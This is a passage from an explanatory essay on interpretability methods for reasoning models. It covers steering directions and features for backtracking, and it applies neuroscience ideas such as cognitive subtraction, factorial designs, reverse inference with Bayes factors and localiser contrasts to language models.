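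The features that raise the probability of "wait" are mostly unsurprising. They are most active on "wait" and "But", and steering with many of them soon produced strings like "WaitWait". Troitskii and colleagues guess that these features simply help produce the word and may have no further role in the reasoning.

The features that suppress "wait" were more varied. Some are active at the end of a trace, such as on its final full stop. Others, when added on a problem about three prime numbers that sum to 100, made the model return to the beginning, bring up unrelated facts or say repeatedly that it didn't know. Returning to the beginning counts as backtracking under Venhoff and colleagues' definition, so a feature that suppresses "wait" can still promote backtracking. Counting only the word would have shown a decrease.

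These descriptions rest on one problem, and some of the steered text is barely coherent. In a broader test on 100 problems from MATH-500, Troitskii and colleagues steered with four features, one at a time, during the first 100 tokens. The typical trace became 21 to 45 percent longer. The longer reasoning again did not clearly improve accuracy, which was between 79 and 84 percent for three of the features and 61 percent for the fourth, compared with 81 percent without steering.

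### Contrast, position and measure

| Source of the direction or features | What the researchers compared | Token position | Main measure of the effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Backtracking passages and all text | The passage and the token before it | GPT-4o's labels |
| Ward and colleagues | Moments before backtracking and comparable moments in all traces | 13 to 8 tokens earlier | Share of "wait" and "hmm" |
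| Cheng and colleagues, confidence | High and low stated confidence | End of an added question | Probability of a backtracking word, then number of proposals |
| Cheng and colleagues, commitment | Final and earlier proposals | End of the proposal | The same |
| Troitskii and colleagues | Each feature's effect on "wait" | Just before "wait" | Reading of steered text |

The contrast in each row measures something slightly different, so the directions differ too. A contrast taken at the backtracking event picks up the wording of the event. One taken a sentence earlier can pick up whatever makes backtracking likely, including the difficulty of the problem. A contrast between final and earlier proposals picks up the preparation for stopping, which in Olmo 3 includes the closing marker itself. Researchers who measure only the word "wait" can't tell these directions apart, because all of them affect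 it.

The name "backtracking direction" is therefore incomplete without the contrast, position and measure used. It also means only that the direction can be used to control backtracking, not that the model relies on it in ordinary runs.

### Three explanations and an experiment

Ward and colleagues hypothesize that several causes combine to produce backtracking, which would explain why there are so many different directions. A contradiction, an implausible number and a long unproductive calculation could each make the model more likely to go back, and each contrast would then find a different mixture of them. The hypothesis also accounts for the weak detection, since no single cause would be present every time.

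Another possibility is that a single confidence signal lies upstream, and low confidence leads to backtracking through later directions such as the one for commitment. That would explain why steering confidence changes backtracking while steering commitment hardly changes stated confidence. Olmo 3 fits this order, since its confidence direction works best at layer 23 and its commitment direction at layer 43, but in the distilled model both work best at layer 46.

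The best independent support comes from a contrast unrelated to backtracking. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule for rewriting a paragraph, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. In the first paragraph after the model had discovered the rule, they compared activations before and after the point where the text satisfied it. On competition mathematics, steering Qwen3-8B towards the "after" side made it backtrack less and answer yes more often when asked whether its answer was correct. It answered yes less often when asked whether its answer was *incorrect*, so the direction doesn't just make "yes" more likely. In ordinary traces, the component along the direction dropped right before the model backtracked. The direction may partly reflect position, because the "after" text comes later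 in the paragraph, but position wouldn't explain why the effect reversed with the inverted question.

Finally, part of each increase in backtracking may be a response to disturbance in general. Noise raises the share of "Wait", and steering along any of the directions above also disturbs the model. Disturbance can't be the whole explanation, because steering the opposite way reduces backtracking, and general damage shouldn't have the opposite effect when the sign is flipped. Disturbance might also contribute to the asymmetry that Cheng and colleagues found, if backtracking words are easier to disturb than confidence ratings.

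To separate the explanations, researchers would need all the directions in one model, on the same problems, and an intervention that stays within the normal range. They could prepare pairs of traces that are identical except that one has reached "17 × 24 is 398" and the other "17 × 24 is 408". On problems where the model goes back more often after the wrong product, they would give the 398 run the confidence component of the 408 run. With $\hat v$ for the confidence direction at unit length and $c$ for the component in the 408 run,

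$$h' = h + (c - h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

This changes the component along $\hat v$ to $c$ and leaves everything at right angles to it alone.

| Intervention | Several causes | One confidence signal | Disturbance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random directions of equal size, with either sign | Little effect | Little effect | More backtracking with both signs |
| Confidence component from the 408 run | Part of the extra backtracking disappears | Nearly all of it disappears | No decrease |
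| All known components from the 408 run | More of it disappears | Hardly any further decrease | No decrease |

If the confidence swap only partly reduced backtracking, the result would be ambiguous, because the direction may capture only some of the model's confidence. The researchers should also ask the model to rate its confidence after the swap. If the rating rises to the level of the 408 run and the model still goes back to the multiplication, something other than stated confidence is contributing. If the rating stays low, the swap has failed and the test needs a better direction.

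Determining the order of confidence and commitment requires a separate test, in which researchers would lower confidence in an early layer and hold the commitment component at its original value in later layers. If backtracking no longer increases, confidence acts through commitment, but if it increases as much as before, each affects backtracking separately.

In all of these runs, researchers would have to count four outcomes separately: the word "wait", a recheck of the same result, a change of method, and a changed result. As before, they would also have to black out marker words for the judges and ban those words in some runs.

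Disturbance and confidence might also be connected. Noise could lower the model's confidence, and the model could then backtrack for the same reason it does after a wrong product. Researchers could test this by adding noise, measuring the confidence component, and then restoring it to its original value. If the additional backtracking disappears, the noise was causing it by lowering confidence rather than through a separate mechanism.

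## Inferring a process from activation

Claim 5 is that the model performs the operation named in the feature's label. Researchers could agree on when a feature is active, which words don't affect it and what ablating it does, and still disagree about this claim, because "the model performs backtracking" has more than one meaning.

### Four meanings of "performs"

Two invented models help to separate the meanings. The process in both cases is working out an answer by way of an intermediate result.

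When asked for 17 × 24, the memorising model writes, "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so 17 × 24 is 408." This passage occurred many times in its training text, and the model reproduces it as a whole. If researchers change 340 to 350 in the trace, the model still writes 408. It also fails on 17 × 26.

The silent model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" and writes nothing else. Internally, it first represents Texas and then uses that representation to reach Austin. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do this, at least in part, on a similar prompt.

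| Meaning of "performs the process" | Memorising model | Silent model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It writes text in the style of the process | Yes | No |
| It has the capacity to get such answers right | Only for memorised problems | Yes, if it also succeeds with other cities |
| It runs the algorithm, computing the intermediate result and then using it | No | Yes |
| It has an internal state with the causal role of the intermediate result | No | Yes |

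A contrast between labelled sentences starts from differences in their style. The labelling model would label the memorising model's sentence as a calculation and would label nothing in the silent model's answer.

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) describes a capacity as a mapping from inputs to outputs over a stated domain. For factual recall, the input is a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital", and the output is the attribute that completes the fact. Whether a model has a capacity depends on the domain, so the memorising model has the capacity to multiply if the domain contains only products it has seen. Vilas and colleagues also warn that different capacities can produce the same behaviour, because models often exploit shortcuts.

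An algorithm is a sequence of steps that yields a capacity, and different algorithms can yield the same capacity. For factual recall, Vilas and colleagues describe a candidate in which the subject, the relation and the combination of the two each boost the attributes associated with them. The model then outputs the attribute with the highest total. Given "The capital of France is", the subject might boost "Paris", "Europe" and "wine", and the relation might boost "Paris", "London" and "Rome". "Paris" gets the highest total because both boost it. "Looking up a fact" is a fair name for the capacity, but it suggests that the model finds an entry for France and reads the capital from it, which is a different algorithm.

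It is easier to show that a model has an internal state with the right causal role than to show which algorithm it uses. For example, the swap from Texas to California gave evidence of such an internal state, but it did not show how the model found Texas or how it gets from a U.S. state to its capital.

Many real traces probably fall between those of the two invented models. If changing 340 to 350 turned 408 into 418, the answer would depend on the written number. The model would then be running the algorithm partly through its own text, and searching the activations at one position could miss the intermediate result.

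### Subtraction and pure insertion

Contrastive pairs follow the same reasoning as cognitive subtraction, a brain-imaging method. Researchers scan people during two tasks that ideally differ in one mental process, subtract one scan from the other, and attribute the remaining activity to that process. *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* (Shulman and Rothman, 2019) traces the idea to the nineteenth-century physiologist Franciscus Donders, who applied it to reaction times. People respond faster when they always use the same hand than when the signal determines which hand to use, and Donders took the difference as the time needed to choose.

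The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. One task engages certain processes, and the other engages the same ones plus process $P$.
2. Adding $P$ doesn't change what the other processes do.
3. The measured activity is the sum of what the processes contribute.
4. Therefore, the difference in activity is the contribution of $P$.

Premise 2 is known as pure insertion. To see what it does, let $N_{ij}$ be the activity of brain region $i$ during task $j$, let $b_{ijk}$ be the part that supports process $k$, and let $b_{i0}$ be activity that supports no process in particular. In a simplified version of Shulman and Rothman's notation,

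$$N_{ij} = b_{i0} + \sum_k b_{ijk}$$

If task 1 is the one that includes $P$, the subtraction gives

$$N_{i1} - N_{i2} = b_{i1P} + \sum_{k \neq P} \big(b_{i1k} - b_{i2k}\big)$$

Under pure insertion, the sum on the right is zero. Otherwise, the difference also contains every change that $P$ causes in the other processes. Better matching of the two texts can't remove these changes, because they come from $P$ itself rather than from a confound.

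Friston, Price and colleagues (1996) argued in *The Trouble with Cognitive Subtraction* that pure insertion is not valid for the way neurons carry out cognitive processes. In their experiment on object recognition and name retrieval, recognising an object activated inferotemporal regions, in the lower part of the temporal lobe, but the amount of activation depended strongly on whether the person was also retrieving the object's name. Retrieving names alone did not activate these regions, so subtraction would suggest that the regions play no part in name retrieval. Friston and colleagues instead concluded from the dependence that these regions do play a part in it when people name objects.

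The formula for a difference in means rests on the same assumption, since it gives the operation one vector $v$ whatever else the text contains. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, but what it adds depends nonlinearly on everything already there, so the operation need not add the same vector in every text. An instruction to reason step by step could change how the model reads the question, which facts it retrieves and how long an answer it prepares, and the difference between the two runs would include all of these changes.

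### A factorial set of prompts

Friston and colleagues' remedy was a factorial design, which varies two processes separately and tests whether the effect of one depends on the other. For the Dallas example, one process is finding the state and the other is finding its capital:

| | Asks for the name | Asks for the capital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives a city | "Dallas lies within a state. The name of that state is" | "Dallas lies within a state. The capital of that state is" |
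| Gives the state | "Texas is itself a state. The name of that state is" | "Texas is itself a state. The capital of that state is" |

The answers are "Texas" on the left and "Austin" on the right. With $A$ for a feature's average activation, the interaction is the effect of giving a city when the prompt asks for the capital, minus the same effect when it asks for the name:

$$I = \big(A_{\text{city,capital}} - A_{\text{state,capital}}\big) - \big(A_{\text{city,name}} - A_{\text{state,name}}\big)$$

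Here are three invented features:

| Feature | City, capital | State, capital | City, name | State, name | $I$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finds the state, whatever the question | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds the state, more actively if a capital is also needed | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Is active only when the model chains the two steps | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Researchers who ran only the capital prompts would get differences of 4, 6 and 5, and the features would look much alike. Pure insertion holds only for the feature with no interaction. Price, Moore and Friston (1997) also recommend looking for what the separate differences have in common, in *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies*. The activation of a feature for finding the state should differ between city and state prompts in both columns, which excludes the chaining feature.

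The interaction also removes some wording confounds. If the word "Dallas" raises a feature by the same amount in both questions, the increase cancels out. But a memorised link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" would produce the same interaction as a chaining feature, so researchers would still need to use obscure cities or swap the state to tell the two apart.

A threshold in the SAE can also create an interaction. Suppose "Dallas" adds 2 to a feature's input, "capital" adds another 2, and the encoder subtracts 3 and replaces negative results with zero. The feature's activation is then 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, although the two contributions only add. To check for this, researchers can compute $I$ for the activation's component along the feature's encoder direction, before the threshold, which is $4 - 2 - 2 + 0 = 0$ in this example.

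In the crossed set for backtracking with and without "Wait", the interaction is 6 for the invented detector of "Wait, it is" and zero for the feature that tracks backtracking regardless of wording.

### Reverse inference and its arithmetic

Subtraction goes from a known difference in process to a difference in activity. Researchers who have labelled a feature "backtracking" often want to go the other way and use the feature to tell when a model backtracks. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, called this step reverse inference:

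1. In earlier experiments, the feature was active when the model backtracked.
2. The feature is active now.
3. Therefore, the model is backtracking now.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the feature may also be active at other times. As Poldrack stressed, the inference can still provide some information, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount. In the form that Jun and Yoo (2018), in *Three Research Strategies of Neuroscience and the Future of Legal Imaging Evidence*, use, with $M$ for the process and $B$ for the activity,

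$$P(M \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(B \mid M)\,P(M) + P(B \mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M)}$$

The result depends on how much more often the feature is active with the process than without it (selectivity) and on how common the process is (the base rate $P(M)$).

Take a feature that is active in 90 percent of backtracking sentences and 10 percent of others. In a balanced set of pairs, half of the sentences backtrack, so

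$$P(M \mid B) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

Now suppose that backtracking makes up 5 percent of the sentences in ordinary traces. Out of 1,000 sentences, 50 backtrack and 950 don't. The feature is active at the same rates as before, in 45 of the 50 and 95 of the 950, so only 45 of the 140 sentences where it is active contain backtracking, or about 32 percent.

| Sentences that backtrack | Active in backtracking sentences | Active in other sentences | Probability of backtracking if active |
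| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| 2% | 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.5% | 90% |

A base rate of 2 percent is plausible if "backtracking" means replacing a wrong answer with a right one, since Kang and colleagues found that such changes are about that rare between successive candidate answers. At a base rate of 5 percent, the probability would return to 90 percent only if the feature were active in no more than about one in 200 sentences without backtracking.

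The ratio $P(B \mid M) / P(B \mid \text{not } M)$ is called the Bayes factor, and it multiplies the odds. The invented feature has a Bayes factor of 9, so it turns even odds into 9 to 1, but odds of 1 to 19 only into 9 to 19. Poldrack used a database of imaging studies to calculate a Bayes factor of 2.3 for inferring language processing from activity in Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe associated with language. It would raise a probability of 50 percent to about 70 percent. On the scale that Jun and Yoo reproduce, any factor below 3.2 is hardly worth mentioning.

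A second feature adds almost no evidence if it responds to the same token as the first, such as "Wait". If two features were independent and each had a factor of 9, their joint factor would be 81, which would raise the probability of the process from the 5 percent base rate to 81 percent.

The figure of 10 percent for other sentences also depends on which sentences the pairs contain. If most of them are plain calculations, the feature may look selective but also be active on every hesitant sentence in a legal argument or a short story. Similarly, Poldrack argues that if a brain region is active during many mental processes, its activity is weak evidence for any one of them.

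The calculation also assumes that we know when $M$ occurs. For backtracking, we usually rely on GPT-4o's labels, so the 32 percent is the probability that GPT-4o would label the sentence as backtracking. If the labels identify a style of writing, even a probability of 99 percent is evidence only of that style.

### Restricted tasks and forward inference

Reviewers of neuroscience papers began to speak of a "reverse inference fallacy". Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, defended the inference as a way to learn about cognitive processes. Poldrack (2013), discussing the paper on his blog before it appeared in print, wrote that he had never considered reverse inference wholly fallacious. He also noted that Hutzler used it in a narrower sense than usual, within a specific task.

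Restricting the task can change the probability considerably. Suppose researchers look only at sentences that directly follow a proposed answer, and 30 percent of these backtrack. If the feature is still active in 10 percent of the others, the probability rises to 79 percent. But most of the others are now rechecks of the same answer, and the feature may well be active on those too. If it is active in 40 percent of the others, the probability is only 49 percent. Both figures apply only to sentences that directly follow a proposed answer, so researchers have to measure selectivity again for each new use.

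Henson (2006) proposed a different use of imaging, which he called forward inference. Researchers start with two theories that disagree about whether two tasks involve the same processes, then compare the patterns of activity during those tasks. Heit (2015), in *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning*, applies this method to a debate about deduction, which is judging what must follow from premises, and induction, which is judging what is probable given them. Some theories explain both with a single set of processes, and others with a mixture of two kinds of process that differs between the tasks. In four imaging studies, the patterns differed somewhat between deduction and induction. Three of these studies showed people identical material and changed only the question. Heit considers these results a good case for the theories with two kinds of process.

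The method assumes that, within the comparison, the same process doesn't occur in different places, but it doesn't require knowing in advance what any brain region does. Heit also notes that both theories may be wrong, and that activity may differ for a reason neither theory mentions, such as how often people answer "yes". He adds that many theories of reasoning make no predictions about the brain. Some studies tried to decide between logical rules and spatial mental models by testing whether reasoning activates the left or the right hemisphere, but Heit doubts that supporters of either theory would give it up over the result.

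For language models, forward inference suits questions that current labels obscure, such as whether rechecking an answer is the same process as abandoning a method. One theory could hold that both begin with a signal of low confidence, and another that a change of method depends on a separate estimate of the model's progress. The two theories then make different predictions about a case in which the model is confident of each step but the calculation is getting nowhere. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) addresses a question of the same form about grammar, and its title gives the answer: several kinds of agreement, which linguists could treat as one phenomenon or as many, depend on shared units.

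### What carries over to language models

Researchers studying language models avoid several of the difficulties neuroscientists face. They can read every activation in a model, whereas a brain scanner measures blood flow or energy use in regions that contain very many neurons. They can also change any activation and repeat a run with everything else exactly the same, whereas a person who repeats a task has already done it once. Jun and Yoo point out that neuroscientists using subtraction manipulate the mental process and observe the brain, although a claim about what a region does requires manipulating the region. With a model, researchers can quickly do both kinds of manipulation. They can also measure base rates on a large sample of the model's own traces, while neuroscientists depend on databases of published studies.

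However, because activations repeat exactly, any two different prompts produce different activations, with no measurement noise to hide small differences. In forward inference, a theory that predicts only "some difference" is therefore always right. To be testable, the theory has to specify the difference beforehand, for example that a named set of features will be active at the last token of the wrong product in one condition and inactive in the other.

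Complete access to a model's activations leaves other problems unsolved. The brain can carry out one process in different places, which Jun and Yoo call degeneracy. In their example, reading can engage either the left parietal cortex or the left putamen, depending on the person. The equivalent in a model would be two features that carry the same information, or one direction that appears under different numbers in different dictionaries. Either would break the assumption behind forward inference. Access to the activations also doesn't make pure insertion true or determine what the labels mean.

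### Localiser contrasts

Some researchers have applied a neuroscience method, the localiser, directly to language models. A localiser is a short, standard contrast, run before the main experiment, that finds the brain regions for some function in an individual person. For language, the person reads sentences and then lists of made-up words, and the regions that respond more to the sentences count as that person's language network.

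AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave ten language models 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words. They recorded every unit (a single entry of the activation vector) at the output of every layer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 such units. They then ranked the units with a t-test and ablated those that responded most strongly to sentences.

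Ablating the top 0.125 percent of units, about 164 in that Llama model, clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks ($d = 0.8$). Ablating the same number of random units had little effect ($d = 0.1$). A Mistral model with 1 percent of its units ablated continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool". The selected units also responded more to natural language than to equations or computer code, neither of which was in the original contrast. These are strong results for a method that works with individual units instead of directions.

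"Language" is still a broad name for what the units do, because sentences differ from lists of non-words in grammar, meaning and familiarity. AlKhamissi and colleagues also note that the ablated models can't understand any task given in words, whereas people with damage to the brain's language areas can often still calculate and reason. The ablation thus shows that the models need these units for language, but it doesn't show whether they need them for anything else.

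AlKhamissi and colleagues used the localiser for the brain's multiple demand network, which responds more to hard problems than to easy ones. They contrasted hard with easy arithmetic, ablated the top 1 percent of units from this contrast and tested ten models on multiple-choice mathematics. If the units supported demanding thought, performance should have fallen most on harder questions, and it clearly did in three of the ten models. For reasoning about other people's beliefs, they contrasted ten stories about someone's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or sign, and found specialised units in four models.

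In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with up to 90 billion parameters. They compared ablating the top-ranked 1 percent of units with ablating a random 1 percent and the least active 1 percent. Ablating the top-ranked units did not lower accuracy significantly more than the controls on any of the six benchmarks. On mathematics, ablating the least active units did the most damage. Ablating units from the arithmetic contrast also lowered accuracy on belief questions more than ablating units from the belief contrast did.

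The small number of stories could explain part of this failure. With ten texts per side and roughly normal noise, 1 percent of irrelevant units would still show a $d$ above about 1.1, so most of the top 1 percent might be there by chance. Hard and easy arithmetic also engage largely the same processes to different degrees, so the contrast may find units that respond to large numbers or to uncertainty. Friston (2006) had already objected to how neuroscientists use localisers. He preferred to build the contrast into a factorial experiment and use it to narrow the search for main effects and interactions, rather than average over every location it picks out.

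A different design has since given much clearer results for reasoning. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of minimal pairs with different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to choosing the right answer over the partner prompt's answer. They took the top 0.1 percent of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with values from the partner prompt, and tested the model on all the other tasks.

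| Domain of the replaced neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

These are averages over six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average value gave similar results. Unlike the sentence localiser, this contrast found language neurons that the models could still reason without. This is probably because a pair such as "the key is" and "the keys are" holds most of language constant. Ranking the neurons by estimated effect rather than by difference in activation probably helped too.

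Shared vocabulary could produce the same grouping, because social problems mention feelings and physical ones mention materials. Han and colleagues therefore ran the analysis on GPT-2, which represents such words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. There, the analysis separated language from the rest but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. The original grouping also remained after further controls for similarity between prompts. The kind of answer may still contribute to the grouping, since arithmetic tasks end in numbers and social ones in words.

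These results are evidence that the models use partly separate machinery for kinds of problems that people solve with separate brain networks. They concern "performs" only in the capacity sense, because two models could each have separate neurons for arithmetic but multiply using completely different algorithms, and neither has to multiply as people do.

### The dispute over human process names

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al.) distinguishes reverse engineering, in which researchers start with a component of the network and try to identify its role, from concept-based interpretability, in which they start with a role and look for components that fill it. Contrastive pairs belong to the concept-based approach. Researchers choose a role such as "backtracking" or "planning" before looking inside the model, and the method returns the best match even if no part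 of the model's computation fills that role.

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about inferring a process from activation. Shulman and Rothman observe that imaging has not found clearly separate regions for the processes in cognitive theories, and that researchers usually attribute this to the scanner or the statistics instead of questioning the list of processes. They cite a survey in which only 11 percent of imaging studies from 2007 to 2011 tested a cognitive theory, while the rest tried to locate processes that researchers assumed to exist. Shulman and Rothman propose dropping process names and relating behaviour directly to total brain activity instead of to differences in activity between tasks.

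For a language model, such a description might read, "Adding this direction at the end of a proposed answer leads to more proposals and barely changes accuracy." This is accurate, and it is about as much as the evidence supports for several of the published backtracking directions. But it doesn't predict what will happen in untested situations, whereas naming a process does, which makes the name both useful and risky. For example, "the model finds the state first" implied that swapping the state to California would produce "Sacramento", and that prediction could have failed.

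Vilas and colleagues also want to keep higher-level descriptions. They think that in many studies, researchers find a component with a causal effect and treat its location as the explanation, without saying what it computes. They note that neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits take part in speech processing, but understood the parts better only after someone proposed the computational steps. Starting from components without any theory doesn't avoid the problem, they argue, because researchers still choose which components to study and which behaviours to record.

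The disagreement is therefore more about which names to use than whether to use them. Human names cover several things that tend to occur together in people. Someone who backtracks has usually noticed a mistake, lost confidence in the result and remembered where to resume. In a model these may occur separately, and the nearly orthogonal directions for confidence and commitment suggest that some of them do. With a narrower label such as "low confidence in the latest number", researchers have less to retract if it is wrong, and they can test it without settling whether the model backtracks as a person would. Ordinary language may also lack words for some steps, such as the algorithm in which subject and relation both boost "Paris".

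Vilas and colleagues recommend severe tests, which an incorrect explanation would very probably fail. They suggest testing the methods on systems whose design is known. The memorising model would be a good one to build. Researchers could train a small network on written derivations for a fixed list of products until it reproduces them all and fails on every other product, then run the usual contrast between derivations and ordinary text. If the procedure labels one of the network's features "multiplication", the same label on a feature of a larger model is not evidence that that model multiplies.
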